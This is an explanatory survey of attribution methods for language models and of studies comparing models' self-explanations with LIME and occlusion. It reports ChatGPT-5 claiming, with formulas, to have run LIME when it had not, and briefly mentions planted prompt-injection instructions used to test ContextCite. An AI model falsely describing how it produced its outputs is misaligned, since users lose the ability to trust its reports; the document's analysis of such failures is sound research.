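Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o mini a puzzle that it answered wrongly in 92.1% of runs and correctly in the rest, using the same prompt each time. Someone who ran the full prompt once, then ran it once with a word removed, might see the answer change and wrongly conclude that removing the word caused it.

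Scoring a fixed answer avoids this problem because the model generates nothing new, but the choice of answer is still partly random. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* runs a prompt 500 times and explains the most frequent response, which works only if responses are short enough to repeat. Hosted models can also return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, so it's worth scoring the full prompt several times first.

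With text-only access, the user has to sample many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one, then compare the two sets. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) measures how similar the original answers are to one another and how similar they are to the new answers. If these two sets of similarities differ by more than chance would explain, the alteration had an effect. The method gives a p-value and an effect size. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) develops the same approach.

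This takes a lot of calls. Suppose a model labels the full review positive in 90 of 100 runs, and the review without "rare" positive in 84 of 100. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The same gap would be significant at the usual 5% level with about 240 runs of each version, but testing all 20 words this way would take around 5,000 calls. Even then, if no word mattered, we would expect one of the 20 to look significant by chance, so the user has to correct for the number of tests.

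A real effect may still have little to do with the word's meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes this point about prompts in general and recommends measuring how much the output changes after harmless edits that shouldn't affect the answer. If removing "rare" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.06 and harmless edits typically lower it by 0.05, the removal did have an effect, but most of it could be a reaction to any edit at all. More runs can't settle this, because they reduce only the random variation.

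### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to find which sentences of a document led a model to write a particular statement. It works as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences, and keep the question and the model's response fixed.
2. Draw random masks, usually 32 to 256, in which each sentence has an even chance of removal.
3. For each mask, compute the probability *p* of the original statement and convert it to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
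4. Fit a linear surrogate with the Lasso. Its coefficients are the scores.

This is LIME with equal weights on all masks, like the toy model at *q* = 1. The scores therefore describe how the model responds when about half the document is missing. The log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they suit a linear surrogate better than probabilities do.

In one example, 32 masks were enough for a document of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression would need at least 99 masks to determine 98 coefficients and an intercept. The Lasso can work with fewer if most coefficients are zero, and the number it needs grows roughly with *k*·log(*d*), where *d* is the number of sentences and *k* is the number that matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that *k* was usually small for news summaries and for questions about Wikipedia articles. They suggest setting aside a few masks to check whether the surrogate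 predicts the model's output on them, because a user can't know in advance whether *k* is small for a new document.

ContextCite was tested on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test removed the one, three or five top-scoring sentences and measured the fall in log-probability. The other compared the surrogate's predictions with the model's actual probabilities on new random masks. With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat occlusion and scores based on attention, gradients or text similarity. The second test favours ContextCite over occlusion because ContextCite's surrogate is fitted to the same kind of masks.

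A test with planted sentences is stronger evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's response and checked whether ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first. It did in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, and on Phi-3-mini in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-generated ones. Some of the misses were attacks that had only partly changed the response. Like other planted clues, these instructions had an unusually strong effect, so ordinary sentences may be harder to rank.

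ContextCite does worse with words than with sentences, probably because a statement depends on more words than sentences and the words interact more. Repeated facts are also harder to attribute. If two sentences state the same fact, about eight of 32 masks remove both, which is enough to give each some credit. If five sentences state it, only one mask on average removes all five, and the surrogate may not capture the fact's importance.

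### MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built MExGen for summarisation and question answering. It scores sentences first, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. In the summarisation experiments, it split at most three sentences. The user can choose any of the log-probability or similarity scores described above.

MExGen's version of LIME, *C-LIME*, uses ten masks per part and removes at most two or three parts at a time. It drops LIME's kernel and gives each number of removals the same total weight. Its scores therefore reflect how the model responds to nearly complete prompts, whereas ContextCite's reflect prompts with half the sentences missing. This makes C-LIME worse at finding repeated facts in long documents. For 100 sentences, for example, it uses 1,000 masks, but any given pair of sentences is removed together less than once on average.

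The table shows how much the model's output changed as Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens. Higher is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable. PartitionSHAP, the SHAP package's method for long texts, scores clusters of tokens.

| Task and model | C-LIME | Occlusion | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
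| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME was best in all five rows, but occlusion came close in three of them with about a tenth of the calls. Someone who can make only a limited number of calls would lose little by using occlusion on those tasks. The models are small and old by current standards, so the gaps may differ on newer ones.

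### Groups of words

ContextCite and C-LIME both give each part a single score, so neither can show that two words matter only together. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where ordinary attributions give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores. Their method, SPEX, also scores groups of words. Its surrogate is

*g*(*m*) = Σ *F*(*k*) · (−1)^(number of words in group *k* that mask *m* keeps),

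where *F*(*k*) is the score of group *k*. Each term changes sign whenever one word of the group disappears. This solves the earlier problem of two negations that cancel out, where LIME scored both words as zero. The surrogate reproduces that model exactly, with 0.5 as a constant and 0.5 as the score of the pair.

A text of 100 words has about 79 million groups of up to five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few of these groups matter and chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. It then uses the model's outputs across these masks to identify which words belong to the important groups. This takes about 20,000 calls to the model for 100 words, but the number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of words.

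On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output under random masks up to 20% better than methods that give each part a single score. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews with a small classifier and on two question-answering datasets with Llama 3.2 3B. They also applied it to the puzzle that GPT-4o mini kept getting wrong, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. They found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This suggests that the model was answering the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one, though a single case is weak evidence.

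Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of calls about tenfold. They noticed that when a group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually do too. ProxySPEX draws random masks, fits gradient-boosted trees (small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and extracts the important groups from the trees. For *n* parts it uses between 2·*n*·log₂(*n*) and 8·*n*·log₂(*n*) calls, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 parts.

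On four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than a Lasso with one score per part. With the same limited number of calls, SPEX mostly did worse than the Lasso. The two cancelling negations are a hard case for ProxySPEX because the pair affects the output, but each word's own effect averages to zero over all masks. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do poorly on such functions. They also concede that groups are harder to read than single scores. A user who wants a short list of important sentences may not need groups.

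### A cheaper stand-in

Another way to save money is to compute explanations from a small model and use them for a large one. Liu and colleagues do this only after two checks. First, they compute explanations from both models for up to 50 examples of a task. They test whether the small model's explanations predict the large model's behaviour on altered inputs at least 90% as well as the large model's own explanations do. Then, for each new input, they check that both models give the same answer.

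They tried this with LIME and KernelSHAP on 12 language models and report that the explanations kept over 90% of their accuracy while costs fell by 88%. The savings depend on the task. With LIME on GPT-4o, the average cost fell by a factor of 8.7 for film reviews but only 3.4 for exam questions.

The checks are sensible for shortening prompts, one of the uses Liu and colleagues tested, because a few wrong explanations do little harm there. They protect an auditor much less, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons and the 90% is an average over a task. If the large model relies on a patient's postcode in rare cases and the small model doesn't, the small model's explanations won't reveal it.

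For occlusion, a safer compromise from *AttriBoT* (2024) is to discard the least important passages using a small model, then test only the rest on the large one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids most of the model calls by learning to estimate the scores from attention weights, which are unavailable for a closed model.

### When the model reasons first

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Removing a word from the prompt can change the reasoning as well as the answer, so the user has to decide whether to keep the original reasoning or have the model write new reasoning.

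Suppose a model reads the film review, writes "The reviewer found the film both entertaining and educational", and answers "positive". If that sentence stays in place, deleting "entertainment" from the review will hardly affect the answer, because the reasoning already contains the evidence. Occlusion may then give every word a score close to zero. These scores measure the words' direct effect on the answer but miss their effect through the reasoning. ContextCite has the same problem with a response such as "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second statement follows from the first, so ContextCite may not attribute it to the document.

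Letting the model reason again captures both effects, but the reasoning varies from run to run. With 100 runs for each version of a 20-word review, occlusion would require the model to reason in full 2,100 times. If the provider hides the reasoning, letting the model reason again is the only option.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reasoning fixed but also explains each step. Its method, AttriCoT, removes each part of the prompt and each reasoning step once. After each removal, it records the log-probability of every later step and of the answer. With ten prompt sentences and 40 steps, counting the answer, this takes 51 passes through the model. In the film example, the scores could link "entertainment" to the sentence about the reviewer, and that sentence to the answer.

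On a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT did up to 15–30% better in removal tests than an earlier method that masks sentences, and 70–165% better than prompting a model to identify the important steps. The tests also kept the rest of the reasoning fixed, so they can't show what the model would have written if a step had been missing. Wei and colleagues accept this limit because it lets them make far fewer calls to the model.

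*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes how to find when a model's reasoning determines its answer. The method stops the reasoning after each step and makes the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after two of ten steps, the other eight may have contributed little. The method excludes questions that the model answers correctly without reasoning, so it probably excludes most simple film reviews.

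## Asking ChatGPT for its own word scores: the 2023 comparison with LIME and occlusion

Explaining one answer with LIME takes hundreds or thousands of calls to a language model, while the model can say which words mattered in the same call that produces its prediction. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether these self-explanations could replace LIME's. They had ChatGPT classify film reviews and score the words, computed occlusion and LIME scores for the same model, and compared the three. They believed theirs was the first rigorous study of word scores that a language model writes about its own predictions, and they used LIME and occlusion as the reference for judging those scores.

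The study's model, identified only as "ChatGPT" and probably GPT-3.5 Turbo, is long out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026, and OpenAI plans to retire the newer GPT-4o in January 2027. The numbers below are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the problems with the method can affect a comparison on any model.

### Four prompts

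Huang and colleagues picked 100 random sentences from the test set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short film reviews with sentiment labels. They used so few because the full set of experiments took about half an hour per sentence. They set the temperature to 0 so ChatGPT always chose the most likely next token. This should make answers repeatable, although Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that identical prompts can still produce different outputs and that a single run isn't definitive.

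ChatGPT had to return a label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a score for every word and punctuation mark from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). It wrote the scores first in the *explain-then-predict* order, and the label and confidence first in the *predict-and-explain* order. Because ChatGPT sometimes refused to judge a review with missing words, both prompts said that the sentence didn't have to make sense.

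The order of the scores and the label matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. Scores written before the label can influence it, but scores written after it can at best correctly describe a decision the model has already made.

Two further prompts, one for each order, asked for only the *k* most important words, without scores. Huang and colleagues worried that a long list of numbers was an unnatural format and might make the explanations less faithful. They define *k* as min(1, ⌊*L*/5⌋) for a review of *L* words, which is never more than 1. But their example asks for three words from a review of 17, so they presumably meant max(1, ⌊*L*/5⌋), which is a fifth of the words, rounded down, with a minimum of one.

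That review begins "A film that takes you inside the rhythms of its subject". ChatGPT named "rhythms", "experience" and "watch" as the top three words. When asked to score every word of the same review, it gave "inside" 0.6 and "watch" only 0.4, so "inside" should have been in the top three. It also left one word out.

### Why the prompt has to stay the same

Changing the prompt can change the model's predictions, so Huang and colleagues treat ChatGPT with two different prompts as two different models. Suppose someone collects ChatGPT's word scores with the explain-then-predict prompt, then computes occlusion scores with a shorter prompt that asks only for a label. If the two sets of scores disagree, ChatGPT's own scores may be wrong, or it may have relied on different words under the two prompts.

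To avoid this, they used the full explanation prompt for every call. For the occlusion score of "like" in "I really like this movie", they ran that sentence and "I really this movie" with the same prompt and ignored the word scores ChatGPT wrote for the shorter one. They did the same for LIME and the removal tests.

The rule is sound, but it slows each call because ChatGPT has to write a full list of scores that nobody will read. In the explain-then-predict order, ChatGPT writes new scores for the shortened review before it predicts, so the occlusion score includes any effect that removing the word has through those new scores.

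The top-*k* lists can't follow the rule, because ChatGPT writes them only when the prompt asks for them. Huang and colleagues ignore the difference and treat each list as if someone else had written it about the explain-then-predict or predict-and-explain model. But the accuracies they print beside the top-*k* results come from the top-*k* prompts, so it isn't clear which prompt's predictions they used.

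### The results

The table gives the averages on five of the removal tests described earlier.

| Order and explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Decision flip on the top word (higher) | Fraction removed before a flip (lower) | Deletion rank correlation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain first: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Explain first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
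| Explain first: self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Predict first: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Predict first: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Predict first: self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 | −0.01 |

Occlusion flips the most decisions, as its design implies. Otherwise, no method consistently wins, and many of the gaps are tiny. With 100 reviews, flip rates of 0.18, 0.13 and 0.16 mean that the decision flipped for 18, 13 and 16 reviews. Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's explanations perform on par with LIME's and could be a low-cost substitute. In a 2024 plain-language summary, they call ChatGPT's explanations "just as good as these older methods".

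For the top-*k* lists, the researchers either removed all *k* words at once or kept only those words. They also took the *k* highest-scoring words from each full explanation.

| Order and explanation | Comprehensiveness at *k* (higher) | Sufficiency at *k* (lower) | Decision flip at *k* (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain first: occlusion | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Explain first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
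| Explain first: self-explanation, all words | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Explain first: self-explanation, top *k* only | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Predict first: occlusion | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Predict first: LIME | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Predict first: self-explanation, all words | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Predict first: self-explanation, top *k* only | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

These results are less favourable to ChatGPT. Removing LIME's words lowered the model score by 0.17 or 0.18, while removing ChatGPT's lowered it by 0.10 or 0.11. The top-*k* lists had the best sufficiency in both orders, but only by 0.01.

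Huang and colleagues also measured how much the explanations agreed on which words were important and in what order. Agreement was low between every pair of methods, including LIME and occlusion, so low agreement isn't specific to self-explanations.

### Explaining changes the predictions

ChatGPT classified 92% of the reviews correctly when the prompt asked only for a label and a confidence. Accuracy was 88% when it predicted first and then scored every word, and 85% when it explained first. With the top-*k* prompts, accuracy was 83% when it predicted first and 80% when it explained first.

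Huang and colleagues think that a score for each word can't adequately capture how a review conveys sentiment, so basing the prediction on such scores makes it less accurate. This could explain why explaining first was less accurate than predicting first, but that gap was only three reviews and could easily be chance. It can't explain the fall from 92% to 88%, because there ChatGPT gave the label before it wrote any scores. That fall must be due to the different instructions or to chance. The label-only prompt also didn't say that the sentence need not make sense.

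Newer models can also lose accuracy when asked to explain their answers. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify images from a few examples. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with the most formal kind, which used statements in a logical language. But *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that having to cite evidence clearly raised accuracy on two of five datasets. GPT-4 was usually slightly more accurate when it predicted first than when it explained first, while the order made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

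The 92% and 85% accuracies are for the same 100 reviews, so ChatGPT must have labeled at least seven of them differently when it explained first. For those reviews, the self-explanation can't explain the answer ChatGPT would have given if the user hadn't asked for an explanation.

### Round numbers

The reviews averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.72 different scores per review when it explained first and 5.69 when it predicted first. Most were round numbers such as 0.5 and 0.75. In a review praising a "portrait of a conflicted soldier", ChatGPT gave "conflicted" −0.5 when it explained first and 0.8 when it predicted first. Huang and colleagues put words with equal scores in random order for the removal tests, so much of the order was due to chance.

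ChatGPT's stated confidences were also round numbers, and every calculation used them as the model score. Its confidence was 0.90 for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." It stayed at 0.90 without "ever" and fell to 0.80 when "greatest" was also removed. It was still 0.80 when only "One of the , movies ." was left. Removing "One" then lowered it to 0.50, a drop three times as large as the one for "greatest", and it stayed there until only a comma remained.

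If the empty text also gets 0.50, comprehensiveness for this order of removal is about 0.25. If the confidence never drops below 0.50, no order can score above 0.36, so a good explanation can't score much higher than a poor one.

Occlusion was affected most, with a score of exactly zero for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT explained first and 54.5% when it predicted first. Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT can infer a missing word, or that it ignores the gap as a person ignores a typing error. Either may be true, but the prediction could also have changed without changing the confidence ChatGPT stated. For example, removing a word could have lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.93 to 0.88 while ChatGPT wrote "0.9" both times. Huang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to token probabilities.

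Later work suggests that much of the problem comes from asking for a number. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models on yes-or-no tasks. Stated confidence had only 1 to 13 distinct levels per model and dataset, with a median of 6. For the two models that returned token probabilities, confidence calculated from those probabilities had 24 to 91 levels. Asking for three decimal places didn't help, and it made the stated confidences worse at ranking cases in all six tests.

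Newer models round their answers as well. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Repeating the 2023 study on a newer model with the same kind of score would therefore have much the same problem.

### A test with a known answer

Occlusion's deletion rank correlation should be 1 by definition, but the values in the results table are 0.00 and −0.02. Huang and colleagues attribute these low values to the many ties, which they broke at random.

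Ties probably don't fully explain the near-zero correlation. If three words in an 18-word review have positive occlusion scores and the other 15 have zero, the three come first in both rankings however the ties are broken, so the correlation should average about 0.4. With eight positive scores and ten zeros, it should average at least 0.7. The correlation could be near zero if most reviews had almost the same score for every word, but there may also have been an error in the calculation. Either way, the test can't be used to judge ChatGPT's scores, because it doesn't show agreement even when occlusion's scores are compared with themselves.

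The study also has no random ranking for comparison. All the comprehensiveness values for ChatGPT lie between 0.15 and 0.27, and a random ranking got 0.218 on the RoBERTa classifier that Zhou and Shah tested. The two models' scores behave too differently to compare directly, but without a random ranking on ChatGPT, the finding that its own word scores are "on par with LIME" could mean that both were little better than chance.

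### Confidence or positivity

The meaning of the model score is also unclear. The prompt asked for ChatGPT's confidence in the label it chose, so an obviously negative review should get label 0 and a confidence near 1. Some answers follow this rule. For example, a review mocking a film whose star is in a coma throughout got label 0 and a confidence of 0.7.

But Huang and colleagues call this number the model's prediction, and in the top-*k* test they count a flip when it crosses 0.5. That makes sense only if the number measures positivity, from 0 for a negative review to 1 for a positive one. Neither meaning fits all of their sample predictions. A review that describes "a hideous, confusing spectacle" has a score of 0.00, which makes sense as positivity but would be strange as confidence. Another review says that a story "flattens instead of sharpens" and has a score of 0.70, which is plausible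 as confidence but too high if it measures positivity. Perhaps ChatGPT mixed the two scales, or perhaps the researchers converted the confidences to positivity without mentioning it and ChatGPT misjudged the second review.

Sun and colleagues convert the label and confidence into positivity, which equals the confidence if the label is positive and 1 minus the confidence if it is negative. A removal test should track the probability of the original label, which is 1 minus the positivity when that label is negative.

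Suppose ChatGPT labels a review negative with a confidence of 0.8. With the explanation's top words removed, it labels the rest positive, also with a confidence of 0.8. Removing those words reverses the decision, but this improves only one of the explanation's three possible scores.

| Model score | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Positivity | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
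| Probability of the original label | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If stated confidence is used, the removal seems to have had no effect, and a rule based on crossing 0.5 misses the flip. The rule catches the flip if positivity is used instead, but comprehensiveness then scores the explanation lower than a useless one. Averaging over positive and negative reviews would therefore cancel much of the credit given to good explanations on the positive ones.

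The comparison between methods also depends on what the model's score means. ChatGPT's word scores run from negative to positive sentiment, so removing the highest scores first removes the positive words first, even from a negative review. In the review about the coma, "good" (0.8) would go first and "coma" (−0.7) last. That order is reasonable if the model's score measures positivity, but nearly backwards if it measures confidence in the negative label. Occlusion and LIME avoid this problem because they calculate their word scores from the model's score. ChatGPT's explanations may therefore be better than they appear in the table. The published results don't show which score the study used, so nobody can work out the size of this effect from them.

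### A small budget for LIME

The lime package's default of 5,000 samples was too slow, since each call to ChatGPT took between six and seven seconds and one explanation would have taken about nine hours. Huang and colleagues instead used ten samples for each token in the review, or 183 per review on average, which took about 20 minutes. ChatGPT's own explanation took one call.

However, LIME is a less reliable reference here because it had to estimate about 18 coefficients from only 183 rounded confidences. The study doesn't compare runs with different seeds, so some of the disagreement between LIME and ChatGPT could be variation between LIME runs. Running LIME ten times on a few of the reviews would have shown how much.

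### Scores copied from the examples

Huang and colleagues tried to get finer word scores by putting four example reviews in the prompt, with word scores they had made up from intuition, such as 0.691 and −0.177. ChatGPT's scores became less round, but it still used few different values and copied some from the examples. It gave "great" 0.825 in a new review, the same score the word had in an example. "The" had 0.033 in an example, and ChatGPT gave 0.033 to 15 of the 25 words and punctuation marks in the new review, including "absolute" and "top".

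This is some of the study's most useful evidence, because it doesn't depend on the removal tests. The researchers chose 0.825 before ChatGPT saw the new review, so ChatGPT can't have got that number by examining how "great" affected its prediction. Huang and colleagues call this behaviour fundamentally flawed, since ChatGPT is imitating somebody else's reasoning. They left examples out of their main experiments, so ChatGPT had no numbers in the prompt to copy, but it may still have been imitating the way people usually rate words.

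### Two explanations for the similar results

The three methods chose different words but did about equally well on the tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or that all three explanations may be mediocre, with a much better one still to be found.

The evidence that the tests failed is strong. The rounded confidences hid most effects, and occlusion scored zero where it should have scored 1. The same kinds of test did separate the methods on RoBERTa, whose score changes more gradually, so the stated confidences are probably the main problem. Huang and colleagues conclude more broadly that such tests may not suit models that reason somewhat like people, since a person couldn't give a precise number for the effect of one word in a sentence of twenty. This is less convincing, because a removal test doesn't require the model to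 know a word's effect. The researcher measures it by running the model with and without the word.

The study doesn't test whether a much better explanation exists. Zhou and Shah's search for the best-scoring ranking could have tested this. Its simplest form, which keeps only one partial ranking at each step, would need about 340 calls for an 18-word review, less than twice as many as LIME used. If the search had found a ranking with far higher comprehensiveness, all three explanations would have been mediocre by that measure. But because ChatGPT's confidences were so coarse, the search might also have picked words like "One", whose removal happened to move the confidence from one round value to another.

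Even if ChatGPT had clearly done better on improved tests, the results would not have shown where its scores came from. A fixed dictionary that lists "wonderful" as positive and "hideous" as negative would also find words whose removal changes a sentiment prediction, although it contains no information about ChatGPT. The study didn't test such a dictionary. If the dictionary's scores had done as well as ChatGPT's, there would be no reason to credit ChatGPT with special knowledge of its own decisions.

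## Later comparisons of self-explanations with other attributions

In the 2023 study of ChatGPT, good explanations were hard to distinguish from bad ones because ChatGPT stated its confidence in round numbers too coarse to show most effects. Later studies mostly use a finer model score or count changes in the answer, but their results still conflict. The largest finds that self-explanations do clearly worse than perturbation methods, while smaller studies find little or no difference between them and other attributions.

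### Matching database records

Teofili and colleagues studied *entity resolution*, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. One shop might list a "Nikon D850" with a "Full-frame CMOS" sensor and another a "Nikon D750" with a "CMOS" sensor, and the model has to answer yes or no. They tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets. Seven were existing benchmarks. A fourth language model generated two more, about fictional books and car parts, so that the three models couldn't have seen the records in training. The last was a stress test with 105 text fields per record.

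Each model gave its answer and, in the same response, scored every field, or every word, for its contribution to the decision. It also wrote a *counterfactual*, an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer. Teofili and colleagues used three styles of prompt. The first described only the task and the two kinds of explanation, the second also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third added ten worked examples with explanations. No prompt told the model how to calculate the scores, because the aim was to test what models produce without such instructions.

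They compared the scores with those of two post-hoc methods designed for matching records. LEMON builds on LIME and masks or replaces parts of the records. CERTA looks for another record that gets the opposite answer and copies more and more of its values into the original until the answer flips. A field's score reflects how often changing it was necessary for the flip.

To test the explanations, Teofili and colleagues removed the top-ranked 10% of the parts, then 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90%. At each step they measured the model's F1, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches the model finds. As with other deletion curves, a smaller area under the curve means a better explanation. The table shows the ranges they report, averaged over the datasets.

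| Explanation | Scores for fields | Scores for words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanations | 0.15–0.32 | 0.13–0.31 |
| LEMON and CERTA | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

All the differences between self-explanations and post-hoc methods were statistically significant. The smallest was 0.048, between LEMON's word scores and those of ChatGPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning. The largest was 0.247, between CERTA's word scores and those of Llama with the plain prompt. Every method did worse on the stress test.

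Part of the gap probably comes from the test, since removal tests favour methods that work by altering the input. The study also has no random or fixed ranking for comparison. All the records in a dataset have the same fields, so a fixed ranking that always put the product name first might do as well as the models' own explanations, although it would contain no information about any particular decision.

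F1 is also an odd measure of faithfulness, because it compares the model's answers with the truth rather than with its original answers. If a model answers "no" whenever too much of a record is missing, its F1 falls to zero because it no longer finds any matches, even though its answers to the non-matching pairs haven't changed. The area therefore mostly reflects how well the explanations identify the evidence for a match. If the model's original answer was wrong, removing what caused the mistake may correct it, which makes a good explanation look worse.

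Some of the published numbers also look like copying errors. ChatGPT-5 and Llama have identical results for their field-level counterfactuals on all ten datasets with all three prompts. Llama's results for LEMON and CERTA are the same for fields as for words on every dataset. The averages may still be roughly right, but the results for individual datasets aren't reliable enough to use.

Even so, the study helps answer whether explanations much better than the model's own exist, which the 2023 comparison left open. By the study's measure they do, because LEMON and CERTA found rankings that made the models' performance collapse much sooner. This holds even if the test favours those two methods, but the study doesn't show how the self-explanations would compare with guesswork.

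### Changing the prompt

Prompts with worked examples generally produced the best self-explanations. Both worked examples and step-by-step reasoning significantly improved the field scores for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, while the style of prompt made little difference for Claude. The improvement from examples is hard to interpret because the models may have copied the examples' ranking. In 2023, ChatGPT had copied word scores from the examples in its prompt, and copying the ranking would work well in a dataset where the same field usually decides the answer.

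Teofili and colleagues also measured how similarly a model ranked the fields of the same pair under different prompts. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. The averages were 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5, 0.29 to 0.66 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. Teofili and colleagues take these values as a sign that the explanations are unstable. But the model may have relied on different fields under different prompts, in which case faithful explanations should differ. One could test this by running LEMON under each prompt and checking whether its rankings change as much.

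The field scores and word scores of the same model hardly agreed. To compare them, Teofili and colleagues gave each field the average score of its words, and the resulting tau was close to zero for every model and prompt. Low agreement isn't specific to self-explanations, because CERTA's averages were only 0.15 to 0.35. Averaging may be part of the problem. If a ten-word product title contains one decisive model number, the nine irrelevant words lower its average, and a one-word price field may score higher.

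The models did better at counterfactuals. When they changed whole fields, their edits reversed the answer in about 63% to 81% of cases. CERTA's edits always reversed it, but that is nearly guaranteed because CERTA keeps changing the record until the answer flips.

Claude's area was about 0.47 lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones with the plain prompt, and 0.48 lower with step-by-step reasoning. Teofili and colleagues conclude that Claude's explanations are much less faithful when it is wrong, and suspect that it may be rationalising. If they calculated these areas from F1, as in the rest of the study, their conclusion is probably backwards. A set of wrong answers contains no correctly identified matches, so its F1 starts at zero. It can rise only if removing the top-ranked fields turns missed matches into correct ones, which would mean those fields had caused the mistakes.

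### Models that claim to have run LIME

For 20 pairs of records per model, Teofili and colleagues continued the conversation after the explanation by asking the model to describe precisely, with formulas, how it had calculated the scores.

ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME. It gave the formula for the kernel, wrote out the linear surrogate and described its scores as the surrogate's coefficients. But it had not run LIME, which would have required classifying many altered copies of the records. It had produced its answer and all its scores in one response. In several other cases, ChatGPT-5 answered that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a simple rule.

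Claude described a rule loosely based on LIME and stated each time that it had not run the full algorithm. Under this rule, fields on which the two records differ get positive scores and fields on which they agree get negative ones, with the size of the score depending on how informative that kind of field usually is. Llama described a different method almost every time, such as comparing word embeddings, measuring the overlap of word frequencies, or giving everything a default score of zero.

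A user who asks for LIME scores in a chat window may therefore get a convincing table with the right equations but scores that no one computed. If there is no record of calls to the model with several hundred altered inputs and their outputs, LIME was not run.

The experiment provides less evidence about where the scores came from. The question presupposed that a procedure existed, which may have encouraged the models to name one. The answers are also self-explanations, so Claude's more modest account could be just as wrong as ChatGPT-5's. Claude's is easy to test, though, unlike ChatGPT-5's, because anyone can check whether the fields that differ got positive scores. Teofili and colleagues call the inability to run such an algorithm a root cause of unreliable self-explanations, but that doesn't follow from these answers, since a model could in principle report which fields mattered without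 running LIME.

### Using self-explanations to narrow the search

If self-explanations are cheap but inaccurate and post-hoc methods are accurate but expensive, it makes sense to combine them. Teofili and colleagues' hybrid, *ELLMER*, works as follows:

1. Ask the model for scores with each of the three prompts, and take the top *k* parts from each list. For fields, *k* is half the total, and for words it is five.
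2. Keep the *k* parts that appear most often across the three lists.
3. If the scores of these parts add up to less than 0.5, increase *k* and try again.
4. Run LEMON or CERTA on the remaining parts only.

The last step reduces the number of possible masks. A pair of records with eight fields has 256, but only 16 if four of the fields stay fixed.

On average, ELLMER's areas were within about 0.01 to 0.03 of those of the method it was built on. The full methods kept a small but significant advantage when Teofili and colleagues combined all their measures. Their abstract reports a cost reduction of "up to an order of magnitude", or at most tenfold, while their results section reports one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens, or a ten- to hundredfold reduction. The abstract's figure is safer to plan with until someone measures the saving on their own data.

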